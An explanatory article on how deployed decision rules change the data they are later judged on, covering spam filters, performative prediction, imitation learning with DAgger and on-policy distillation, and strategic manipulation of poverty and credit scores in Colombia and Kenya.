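# Policy-induced distribution shift: how a deployed classifier changes the data it is later evaluated on

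## What it means for a decision rule to change its own data

Policy-induced distribution shift is a change in a machine-learning system's input data caused by the use of the system itself. "Policy" here means a decision rule, which is a learned function that turns what an institution knows about a person or situation into a prediction or an action. A classifier is a decision rule with only a few possible outputs, such as "spam" and "not spam".

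A spam filter is an everyday example of a decision rule that changes its own data. An email provider collects many messages, has people mark the junk, and fits a filter that catches nearly all of it. Once the filter is running, senders notice that messages with the telltale words no longer get through, and they begin to misspell those words or pad their messages with harmless text. A few months later, the incoming junk looks different because of the filter. *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, points out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data miner's actions don't affect the process generating the data, but that in spam, fraud and intrusion detection, a classifier can get worse quickly after launch as its opponents learn to beat it.

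### What the usual test assumes

A data distribution gives the probability of each combination of features and outcomes in a population, such as the probability that a message contains the word "prize" and is junk. A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the actual outcome. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Deployment means putting a rule to use, so that its outputs affect people or the environment. Before deployment, developers usually score the rule on a static test set, a fixed collection of cases that they gathered earlier and kept out of training.

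Predicting how a classifier will perform in use from its test results relies on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, which holds that training, test and future cases are all drawn independently from the same distribution. If that is true, the held-out cases are a fair sample of future ones. A filter that misjudges 2% of ten thousand held-out messages will then misjudge about 2% of next year's messages, with some sampling error that shrinks as the test set grows. A large part of this inference's appeal is that it doesn't require understanding how the filter works inside.

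The spammers break the assumption that cases are identically distributed. They also break the assumption that cases are independent, though people mention this less. The new messages depend on the filter, which depends on the old messages it was trained on.

A decision rule causes a shift in its data if the shift would not have happened without the rule's deployment. Many shifts have other causes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and then used in snow, which would have fallen whether or not anyone deployed the predictor. By contrast, if a system that warns drivers of a coming collision works, drivers brake, and crashes become rarer in the data because of the warnings. That shift is the purpose of the product, and Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts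 are neither good nor bad in themselves. A before-and-after comparison alone can't show whether the rule caused a shift. If an email provider's spam filter becomes less accurate in December, the cause may be senders who have adapted to it or ordinary Christmas advertising, and the provider needs a comparison group to tell them apart.

Much research on distribution shift considers only shifts that the model does not cause. *WILDS* (2020), a well-known benchmark of real-world shifts, covers only settings where the data distribution is independent of the model. It lists recommendation systems, decision systems and fraud detection among the cases it excludes.

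### The ways a rule acts on its data

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorted the cases by which part of the process the decision changes. Their scheme covers most of the ways a decision rule can change its own data.

A decision can change people's **features**, the inputs the rule reads. Pagan and colleagues split this category in two, because a measured feature can change while the person stays the same. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, which is an input to the next decision. A user's viewing history depends on what the recommender displayed, whether or not the user's interests have changed. Reading recommended news may also change the interests themselves. Some people, including the spam senders, alter their features on purpose to get a better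 decision, which is known as strategic response. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) imagine a family that learns that a model of student success counts the books in the home, and buys more.

A decision can also change the outcome that the rule predicts. In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A decision can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals where a forecast of readmission triggers follow-up care that prevents the readmission. For Pagan and colleagues, the altered outcome forms a loop only if someone later uses it, for instance to retrain or validate the model. That is the right definition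 of a loop, but the forecast is inaccurate even without one, because a bank that never retrains still has a default model that ignores the effect of its own interest rates.

A decision rule can also change **who stays** in the data. Speech-recognition products have worked worse for non-native speakers, and Pagan and colleagues describe what happens if those speakers stop using the product. The developer then receives recordings only from native speakers, so the next model fits them even better and everyone else even worse. The problem is hard for the developer to notice because the people it affects are no longer in the data.

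Sometimes a decision rule changes only what is recorded, while the people and their outcomes stay the same. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, an employer learns about the skills of the candidates it hired, and police departments record crime where they patrol. This is usually called selective labels. More data do not help much by themselves, because the same decisions determine which cases are recorded.

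Systems that produce content change data in a way that Pagan and colleagues' scheme, which is built around decisions about individuals, does not really cover. Their output goes onto the internet, which developers scrape to train later models. *Data Feedback Loops* formalises this cycle and tracks how a bias in the first model's predictions grows or remains steady over time. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a dataset of biographies, repeated training on synthetic text widened demographic disparities while general language-modelling performance stayed fairly stable, so the usual warning signs came late.

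One decision can do several of these things. A lender that charges a risky applicant more may make default more likely, lower the applicant's credit score if they default, and send the applicant to a competitor.

Statisticians also classify shifts by which part of the distribution changed. In a covariate shift, the mix of features changes but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a triage system that changes which patients arrive but not what their symptoms mean. In a concept shift, the relation between features and outcomes changes, for example when follow-up care prevents readmissions among patients whose recorded features match those of patients readmitted last year.

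### The distribution map and performative risk

Perdomo and colleagues put all of this into one piece of notation. Let θ stand for the parameters of a rule, the numbers that training adjusts, and let z = (x, y) be one case with features x and outcome y. The loss of the rule on that case is ℓ(z; θ). Ordinary supervised learning fixes a distribution D and looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss on it:

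Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

The new element is the distribution map, D(θ), a function that takes a rule's parameters and returns the data distribution that results from deploying that rule. The quantity to care about is then the performative risk, the expected loss of a rule on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters θ now appear in both the loss and the distribution D(θ). If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the parameters affect only the loss, and the ordinary theory applies.

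A toy example from the same paper shows the effect of the second appearance. A coin has a feature x that is either +1 or −1. The rule predicts a probability of heads of ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, so ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. With illustrative values of μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, before anyone makes predictions (θ = 0), coins with x = +1 land heads 70% of the time and the others 30%. A developer who fits the rule to those data gets θ = 0.2, which predicts exactly 70% and 30%. The expected squared error is 0.21, all of it due to the randomness of the coin. After deployment, the true probabilities move to 74% and 26%. The predictions are now wrong by four percentage points, but the expected error falls to 0.194 because the coins have become easier to predict. With ε = −0.2, the probabilities move to 66% and 34%, and the error rises to 0.226.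 The error on a static test set collected before deployment would be about 0.21 in both cases.

So the test score can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and a better score after launch is no proof that the rule describes the world correctly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same main title by two members of the original team, make this precise with an identity. If φ is the rule currently in use, then

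PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + (Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))).

The first term is the new rule's loss under present conditions, which can be estimated from held-out data collected under those conditions. Lowering it is learning in the familiar sense. The bracket is the change in loss caused by moving the population, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering it steering. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that a recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by changing its users into people whose clicks are easier to predict.

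The map D(θ) is a deliberate simplification. It isolates one cause of change, the deployed rule, and ignores others such as the snow. It also assumes that deploying the same rule at two different times produces the same distribution. Real spam senders remember the tricks they learned against an earlier filter, and later versions of the theory add a state that carries over. A more practical problem is that the institution rarely knows the map. It sees D(θ) only for the rules it has deployed and has to guess at the rest. This is partly why the theory has two notions of a good rule. A stable rule is one that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged, and an optimal rule is one with the lowest performative risk.

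### Several parties responding to one another

In many of the cases above, D(θ) summarises what people do once they face the rule, though the notation does not show this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore interpret the search for an optimal rule as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader commits to a move and the followers then choose their best reply, with the institution as leader and the population as followers.

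The institution also responds in turn when it retrains, and it usually has rivals. A lender's applicants include people whom another lender has just refused, so the first lender's data depend on the second lender's rule, and vice versa. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of distribution shift, which single-agent approaches ignore or treat as an outside disturbance. Q-learning, a basic method for learning by trial and error, reliably finds the best policy for one learner under modest conditions, but with several learners it can cycle without ever settling. The report's best-known case of runaway feedback is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another's trades. Later studies concluded that the trading programs had contributed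 to the crash but had not caused it.

### The older argument about public forecasts

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning, because economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcomes they predict. The Austrian-school economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"; Morgenstern, 1928) that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that a forecast with enough authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome.

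Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, asked whether some forecast could still come true even though publishing it would change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon wrote about election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

In one dimension, a graph shows that some forecast must come true if the outcome R(p) varies continuously with the published forecast p. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome, both from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true where the curve of R meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, since R(p) = p there. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because the outcome cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it because the outcome cannot be above 1. A continuous curve must therefore touch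 the diagonal somewhere. For example, if underdog sympathy makes a candidate's vote share 0.7 − 0.3p when the published forecast is p, a forecast of 70% yields 49%, while a forecast of about 54% yields about 54%.

The argument requires the outcome to change continuously with the forecast. Suppose every driver takes a road when the forecast says it will be less than half full and avoids it otherwise. The outcome then jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half. The curve never meets the diagonal, where outcome equals forecast, so no published forecast can be right.

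Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may never find it, because doing so requires knowing R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera also describes a case that should concern anyone who judges forecasts by their accuracy. When people do whatever they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a forecast that everyone believes can come true because announcing it causes the outcome, even if no correct forecast was available in private.

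The 1954 result counters Morgenstern's claim of impossibility but does not resolve most of his practical worry. It also concerns only one forecast of one aggregate number. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three differences in machine learning: a model makes a separate prediction for each individual, those predictions can change features as well as outcomes, and the model may be too simple to fit the population perfectly under any conditions. With such a model, a rule that agrees with the data it produces may still be worse than some other rule.

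### Names for the phenomenon

Researchers have not settled on a term for this kind of shift. *Performative* prediction is the most common, and Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something by being spoken ("I apologise"). Fybish and Susnjak use *endogenous* shift, to distinguish it from exogenous changes such as an ageing population, and also "performative drift". Krueger and colleagues coined *auto-induced* distributional shift for an algorithm that changes the distribution of its own inputs. *Model-induced* distribution shift comes from *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024), which applies the term when the outputs of earlier models enter the training sets of later ones, and includes both performative prediction and the decay of generative models. Work on spam senders like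 those of Dalvi and colleagues usually uses none of these terms and belongs to a separate literature on adversarial classification.

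## A driving program trained on a human driver's data

In the simplest case of policy-induced shift, the program changes its data only by moving the vehicle to places the training data doesn't cover. The road and the correct way to steer stay the same, and no one adapts to the program.

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in a coarse camera image of the road and put out a steering direction. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1989), learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes rather than from a human driver. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human's driving, but he foresaw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of getting back to the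 middle of the road after a mistake.

Pomerleau made the switch soon afterwards. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network trained on each camera image paired with the driver's steering. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on stretches of road that were not in its training data. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no images from a metre too far to the left and no examples of steering back from there. A slight steering error by the network would take the van to such a position.

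Pomerleau created the missing views with software that shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. The software used geometry to calculate the corrected steering for each. This works when a developer can calculate both what the camera would show and the right response, which is difficult for most tasks.

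ALVINN also had ordinary mismatches between training and use. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau recalls that a network trained on drawings of gently curving roads became confused at a sharp real bend. This mismatch existed before the van moved, and better drawings would have fixed it, whereas the recovery problem appears only once the network is steering.

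### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how much worse the program can drive than the human. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, and let e be the fraction of steps on which the program chooses a different action from the human in positions that the human visits. A static test set of recorded drives estimates e. Each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, with 1 for a step spent off the road. The program's expected total penalty can exceed the human's by as much as T²e.

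Until the program first departs from the human's choice, it is in positions that the human also reaches, so its error rate is e. The chance that it departs somewhere in T steps is therefore at most Te. After that, the training data no longer constrain what it does, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Multiplying Te by T gives T²e, which is where the square comes from.

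Two programs can both be 99.9% accurate on held-out recordings of the human driver (e = 0.001) but spend very different amounts of time off the road. Over a drive of T = 100 steps, a program that recovers one step after each error spends an expected Te = 0.1 steps off the road. If the first error instead leaves the car off the road for the rest of the drive, the chance of being off the road at step t is 1 − 0.999^t, which sums to about 4.9 expected steps, within the bound of 10. Doubling the drive to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8.

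Some tasks do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a non-driving example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training the program always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With the same T and e, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

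Here, D(θ) is the mix of positions that a program with parameters θ reaches. The right action in a given position does not change, so this is a covariate shift. Ross and colleagues aimed to find the program with the lowest expected loss in the positions it reaches itself. That expected loss is now called performative risk, a term that came into use about a decade later.

The harm an error does also depends on the road. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They show that a program with error rate e *in the positions it reaches itself* has an extra cost of at most uTe over T steps. The value of u might be a few steps beside a wide grass verge, but it is close to T beside a cliff, because the human could not rescue the car either. Better training data can't lower the bound much in that case.

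### DAgger

This suggests measuring and reducing errors where the program actually goes. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does so as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first program on the recording.
2. The current program performs the task, and the developer records every state it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
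4. The developer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new program on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the developer keeps the program that performs best in validation.

Early programs make mistakes that lead them into many states a better program would never visit. The developer can therefore let the expert take over at random for a share of the steps, and reduce that share each round.

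After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the programs is guaranteed to have an error rate, on the states it visits itself, close to that of the best single program on all the states collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and plenty of data in every round. The guarantee doesn't cover how good that best single program is. If the chosen type of program is too simple to handle both normal driving and recovery, DAgger will find a program only about as good as that type allows.

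DAgger is a form of repeated retraining, but its setting is easier than that of a bank or a spam filter because the expert's answer for a given state doesn't depend on which program is running, so the old data remain correct.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human provided the steering data, and the program learned to steer using a linear function of the pixels in a 25-by-19 image. The track floats in space, so the kart falls off if it turns badly. The program trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that mixes several programs at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds of roughly 1,000 data points each. The program trained with DAgger almost never fell after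 five rounds and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that had full access to the game's internal state. Stages averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's best program covered 3,030 units on average, and the simpler version, which used the expert's control only in the first round, covered 2,980. Plain imitation again levelled off at a lower score. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario pressed up against one, and the program that learned from them got stuck in that position. DAgger's early programs got stuck too, but the expert labelled those moments, and later programs learned to get free.

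DAgger had a much smaller effect in a third test, on handwritten words. The program was 82% accurate when it read each letter separately and 83.6% accurate when it also used the previous letter as an input. DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on the program's own output, so there was less shift to correct.

### When recordings alone are enough

DAgger needs an expert to label many of the program's mistakes, which can be expensive or impossible. Plain imitation from recordings, called behaviour cloning, has remained the usual practice. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked whether the quadratic penalty is unavoidable for behaviour cloning.

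The older analysis bounds the error rate e at roughly 1/n after training on n recorded drives, then multiplies by T² to get an extra cost of at most roughly T²/n. Foster and colleagues instead analyse training with log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the human's action, and they take the whole drive as the unit of error. The chance that program and human disagree anywhere in a drive is the same whichever of them is driving, because they are in the same places until they first disagree. The human's recordings are therefore enough to bound this chance, with no correction for the shift. Foster and colleagues show that it falls roughly as 1/n, however long the drive is. A drive with a disagreement adds at most T to the cost, so the extra cost is at most about T/n.

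The T²e bound still holds for a given e, but its worst case occurs only when errors are scattered thinly over many drives. In the example above, a 0.1% error rate per step puts an error in nearly 10% of drives. Log loss directly limits the share of drives that contain an error.

This result depends on three conditions. One of the candidate programs must behave exactly like the human, the program must use the same parameters at every step, and the human must always act the same way in the same state. If the human's choices are partly random, the number of recordings needed can grow with T² again. Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert stayed level or shrank slightly as the task got longer.

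That is hard to reconcile with the racing kart, whose imitator stayed bad however many laps of training data it had. The most likely explanation is that the imitator didn't meet the condition about exact behaviour, since a linear function of a few hundred pixels almost certainly can't reproduce a person's steering. Foster and colleagues say that their result may not account for this kind of mismatch.

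A steering angle is continuous, so a program almost never matches the human driver's angle exactly, and counting disagreements is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. A deviation that grows by 10% per step, for example, is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

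In their proof, Simchowitz and colleagues imagine two vehicles that respond differently to the controls, each with its own expert. The recordings don't contain enough information to identify the learner's vehicle, and the steering that corrects an error in one amplifies it in the other. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both but a poor imitation of either expert. When the researchers simulated a system of this kind, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than every program that had learned from the expert.

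This result is about specially built systems and doesn't show that ordinary robots behave this way. It covers programs whose action varies smoothly with the current state, with at most fixed random noise added. In the same simulation, programs that committed to four or eight actions at a time did much better, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by a more complicated random process. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. Pomerleau did something close to this by hand with his shifted images. If the system is unstable when left alone, there are cases that no method can handle using only recordings.

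### Language models that train on their own mistakes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. A student trained only on the teacher's text is in the same position as ALVINN, because in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this exposure bias. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the quadratic bound to this setting, counting tokens instead of steps. Standard next-token training uses log loss and the same parameters for every token, as Foster and colleagues require, but a small student usually can't behave exactly like a large teacher.

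On-policy distillation is DAgger's idea applied here. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes, with credit to DAgger, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token. Training then pushes down the tokens to which the student gave a much higher probability than the teacher did. The score for each token is

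log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token),

where π is the probability that a model gives the token after the text so far. The average of this score over the student's own text is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

In one of the lab's examples, a small student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning, but not the final answer, which, though wrong, was entirely predictable from the text before it.

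The lab first trained a student with 8 billion parameters on teacher-written solutions to 400,000 math problems, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. It made this estimate by extrapolating a trend, and it sells the training service it used. The lab was replicating work by the developers of the Qwen3 models, who had reported 67.6% after reinforcement learning and 74.4% after on-policy distillation, which took about a tenth of the computing time.

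The developers of MiMo and GLM-5 have since also adopted the method. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies it to models with parameters compressed to a few bits each. The method differs from simply training on model-written text, which a later section covers, because a fixed teacher scores every token.

On-policy distillation can also fail. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that a teacher with higher scores doesn't help unless it has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. DAgger also relies on an expert who gives good advice in every state, which weakens the analogy with distillation. The Mario planner could give such advice because it had the whole game to calculate from, but a teacher model continuing a student's half-finished, mistaken solution may be far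 from anything in its training. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) therefore first uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue text that the student began. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three pairs of models, students of these adapted teachers were more accurate on average than students trained by ordinary on-policy distillation.

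## Poverty scores that applicants learn to change

A score that decides who receives money or insurance gives people a reason to change its data deliberately, whereas a driving program changes its data by accident.

### Colombia's poverty index

In the early 1990s, Colombia began to direct its social spending at poor households. To identify them, interviewers went door to door with a questionnaire for a census called SISBEN, the Spanish abbreviation of "System of Beneficiary Selection". A formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education, earnings and household members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 housing, food and education programs also used the score to decide eligibility. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality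 ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Without interference, the number of families should change smoothly from one score to the next, as it did until 1997. Sometime after July of that year, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, a sharp drop appeared exactly at the cutoff, with many families scoring 47 or just below and far fewer scoring just above. By 2001, the drop was nearly twice as large.

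Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. They applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no such reason to lie, and found no drop. The formula doesn't naturally produce more scores just below 47, since the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers spread smoothly across the scale. A recession in 1999 may have made families poorer, but it would not have clustered their scores at one number.

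The records suggest that officials, more than applicants, manipulated the scores. On one day, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all with a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with 50% of respondents in the 1993 survey. When they recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the final number.

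Officials may have had a political motive. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in the six months before a vote, which fits the idea that officials traded eligibility for support. That estimate uses only 132 observations. In the abstract of the 2011 journal version, Camacho and Conover call the behaviour corrupt. Applicants may also have cheated, but the evidence for this is anecdotal, such as stories of families hiding their possessions or borrowing one another's children for the interview.

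By a rough calculation, about three million people in a country of some 40 million had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of that money may not have been wasted, because a lower score corrected the formula's mistake for any family in need that it had missed.

The cheating also damaged the data that researchers would use to evaluate the programmes. Researchers typically measure the effect of health insurance by comparing families just below the cutoff with families just above it, assuming they are otherwise alike. After 1997, the group just below the cutoff included families whom an official had chosen to favour, so the comparison could misstate the effect of insurance.

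### Benefit minus cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of behaviour as a game. The institution publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features to maximise their benefit minus the cost of the change.

Suppose a family is truly poor if its score is below 50 before anyone reacts to the rule, and the programme accepts every family with a recorded score below 50. Lowering the score by one point costs a family 1, and the benefit is worth 8. A family at 53 gains by paying a little over 3 to get below the line. A family at 60 would have to pay more than 10, so it does nothing. All the families between 50 and 58 move below the line, and the programme accepts them by mistake. If there are 100 families for every point on the scale, the programme makes 800 mistakes. The recorded scores now have a pile just below 50 and a gap just above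 it, which is a tidier version of the Colombian pattern.

The institution can anticipate this by lowering the cutoff to 42. Families between 42 and 50 then find it worthwhile to get their scores below 42, while families above 50 would need a larger change than the benefit justifies. The programme then accepts exactly the families that are truly poor.

A static test set of scores collected before launch would rank these two cutoffs in the wrong order. On those scores, a cutoff of 50 makes no mistakes, while 42 wrongly refuses 800 families. After launch, 50 makes 800 mistakes and 42 makes none. In the notation of performative prediction, the cutoff is θ, and the families' responses determine D(θ).

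The institution could work out the right cutoff only because it knew what a point cost applicants. With many features, it needs to know the cost of changing each one, and the calculation is harder. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, but they found an efficient method for certain kinds of cost.

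### Measuring the costs in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020) measured how hard it is for people to change the behavior an algorithm scores, using a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that estimate creditworthiness from how people use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that collected similar data, such as the number and timing of calls and texts, and paid people according to what it predicted about them.

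In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour, so the researchers could record what they did naturally. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one particular behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. When they joined, participants had also discussed ways to change each type of behaviour, because real borrowers would have time to discover them. For each US cent offered per text, participants sent about 25 more texts that week. Each cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

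To turn these responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour and someone changes it by d units, they gain βd and pay ½cd², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The difference is largest at

d = β/c.

So the response doubles if the reward doubles, and halves if the behaviour is twice as hard to change. The estimated c was 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.591 for outgoing calls, in cents per squared unit.

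The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to predict a person's income, score on an intelligence test or overall phone activity. The ordinary rule used LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum and drops the less useful features. The robust rule minimised the error that would remain *after* everyone had responded:

average of [y − β₀ − β(x + β/c)]²,

where y is the true value, β₀ is a constant and x is the person's natural behaviour. This is performative risk, with an estimated cost model in place of the unknown map D(θ). The full version has many features and lets the cost differ from person to person.

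High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the ordinary income rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. By the formula above, someone with average costs should make about one more call and send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule reduced the reward for calls slightly, to 0.542 cents, and the penalty for texts much more, to 0.107 cents. Under that penalty, the same person should send only about three fewer texts a week. The robust rule also replaced a small reward for incoming texts with a penalty on evening ones.

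In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom it classified as, for example, high earners. Some participants knew only the goal, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for their earnings. The typical error, as a root mean squared error in US dollars, was as follows across all three predicted traits:

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before any incentive | 3.70 | 3.75 |
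| With an incentive, formula secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| With an incentive, formula disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

On the data collected beforehand, the ordinary rule looked slightly better than the robust rule, just as the cutoff of 50 did in the example. Once the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the ordinary rule's. A newer draft, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), estimates that disclosure worsened the ordinary rule's performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule's by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points).

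These errors are large next to the average payment of about $3 a week. The simple three-feature models explained less than 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence, but about 62% in phone activity. The evidence of how people responded to the full formulas is also noisy. Participants who saw the income formula sent about 16 fewer texts and made 12 more calls, as the formula rewarded, but the standard errors were almost as large as the changes. The experiment gives decent evidence that anticipating the response helps, but much weaker evidence that the model describes each person's response correctly.

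Few institutions could run an experiment like this before launching a rule. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how much each reward would change behaviour. Their answers implied costs of changing each behaviour that had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs but were too low overall. An institution relying on such guesses would know roughly which features to distrust, but would probably give them too little weight.

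### Who pays for a robust rule

Moving the cutoff from 50 to 42 in the poverty example makes the programme accurate, but it also shifts the burden of qualifying from better-off families to truly poor ones. With the cutoff at 50, 800 better-off families spend an average of 4 each to get in, while the truly poor families spend nothing. With the cutoff at 42, the better-off families spend nothing, and 800 truly poor families spend an average of 4 each, which is half the value of the benefit meant for them.

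In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define the "social burden" of a rule as the effort or money that qualified people must spend to be accepted. They prove that in their model, an institution can't protect itself against strategic behaviour without increasing this burden.

The objection becomes stronger when some people can change their scores more cheaply than others, because no single cutoff is then right for everyone. Suppose half of the families know someone at the town hall and pay half as much per point. They can lower their scores by 16 points, while the other families can lower theirs by only 8. With a cutoff of 42, the programme wrongly accepts well-connected families with true scores between 50 and 58. Lowering the cutoff to 34 keeps them out, but the programme then refuses poor families without connections whose true scores are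 between 42 and 50. A cutoff of 38 produces some of each mistake.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) found this pattern more generally in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. When one group finds it harder to change the features a classifier uses, the institution's best rule accepts some unqualified people from the advantaged group and rejects some qualified people from the other.

Björkegren and colleagues estimated from the Kenyan data that a person at the 90th percentile of ability to change their phone behaviour found it 2.5 times easier to do so than a person at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill accounted for only a small part of this difference, so an institution couldn't easily correct for it by asking people how skilled they are.

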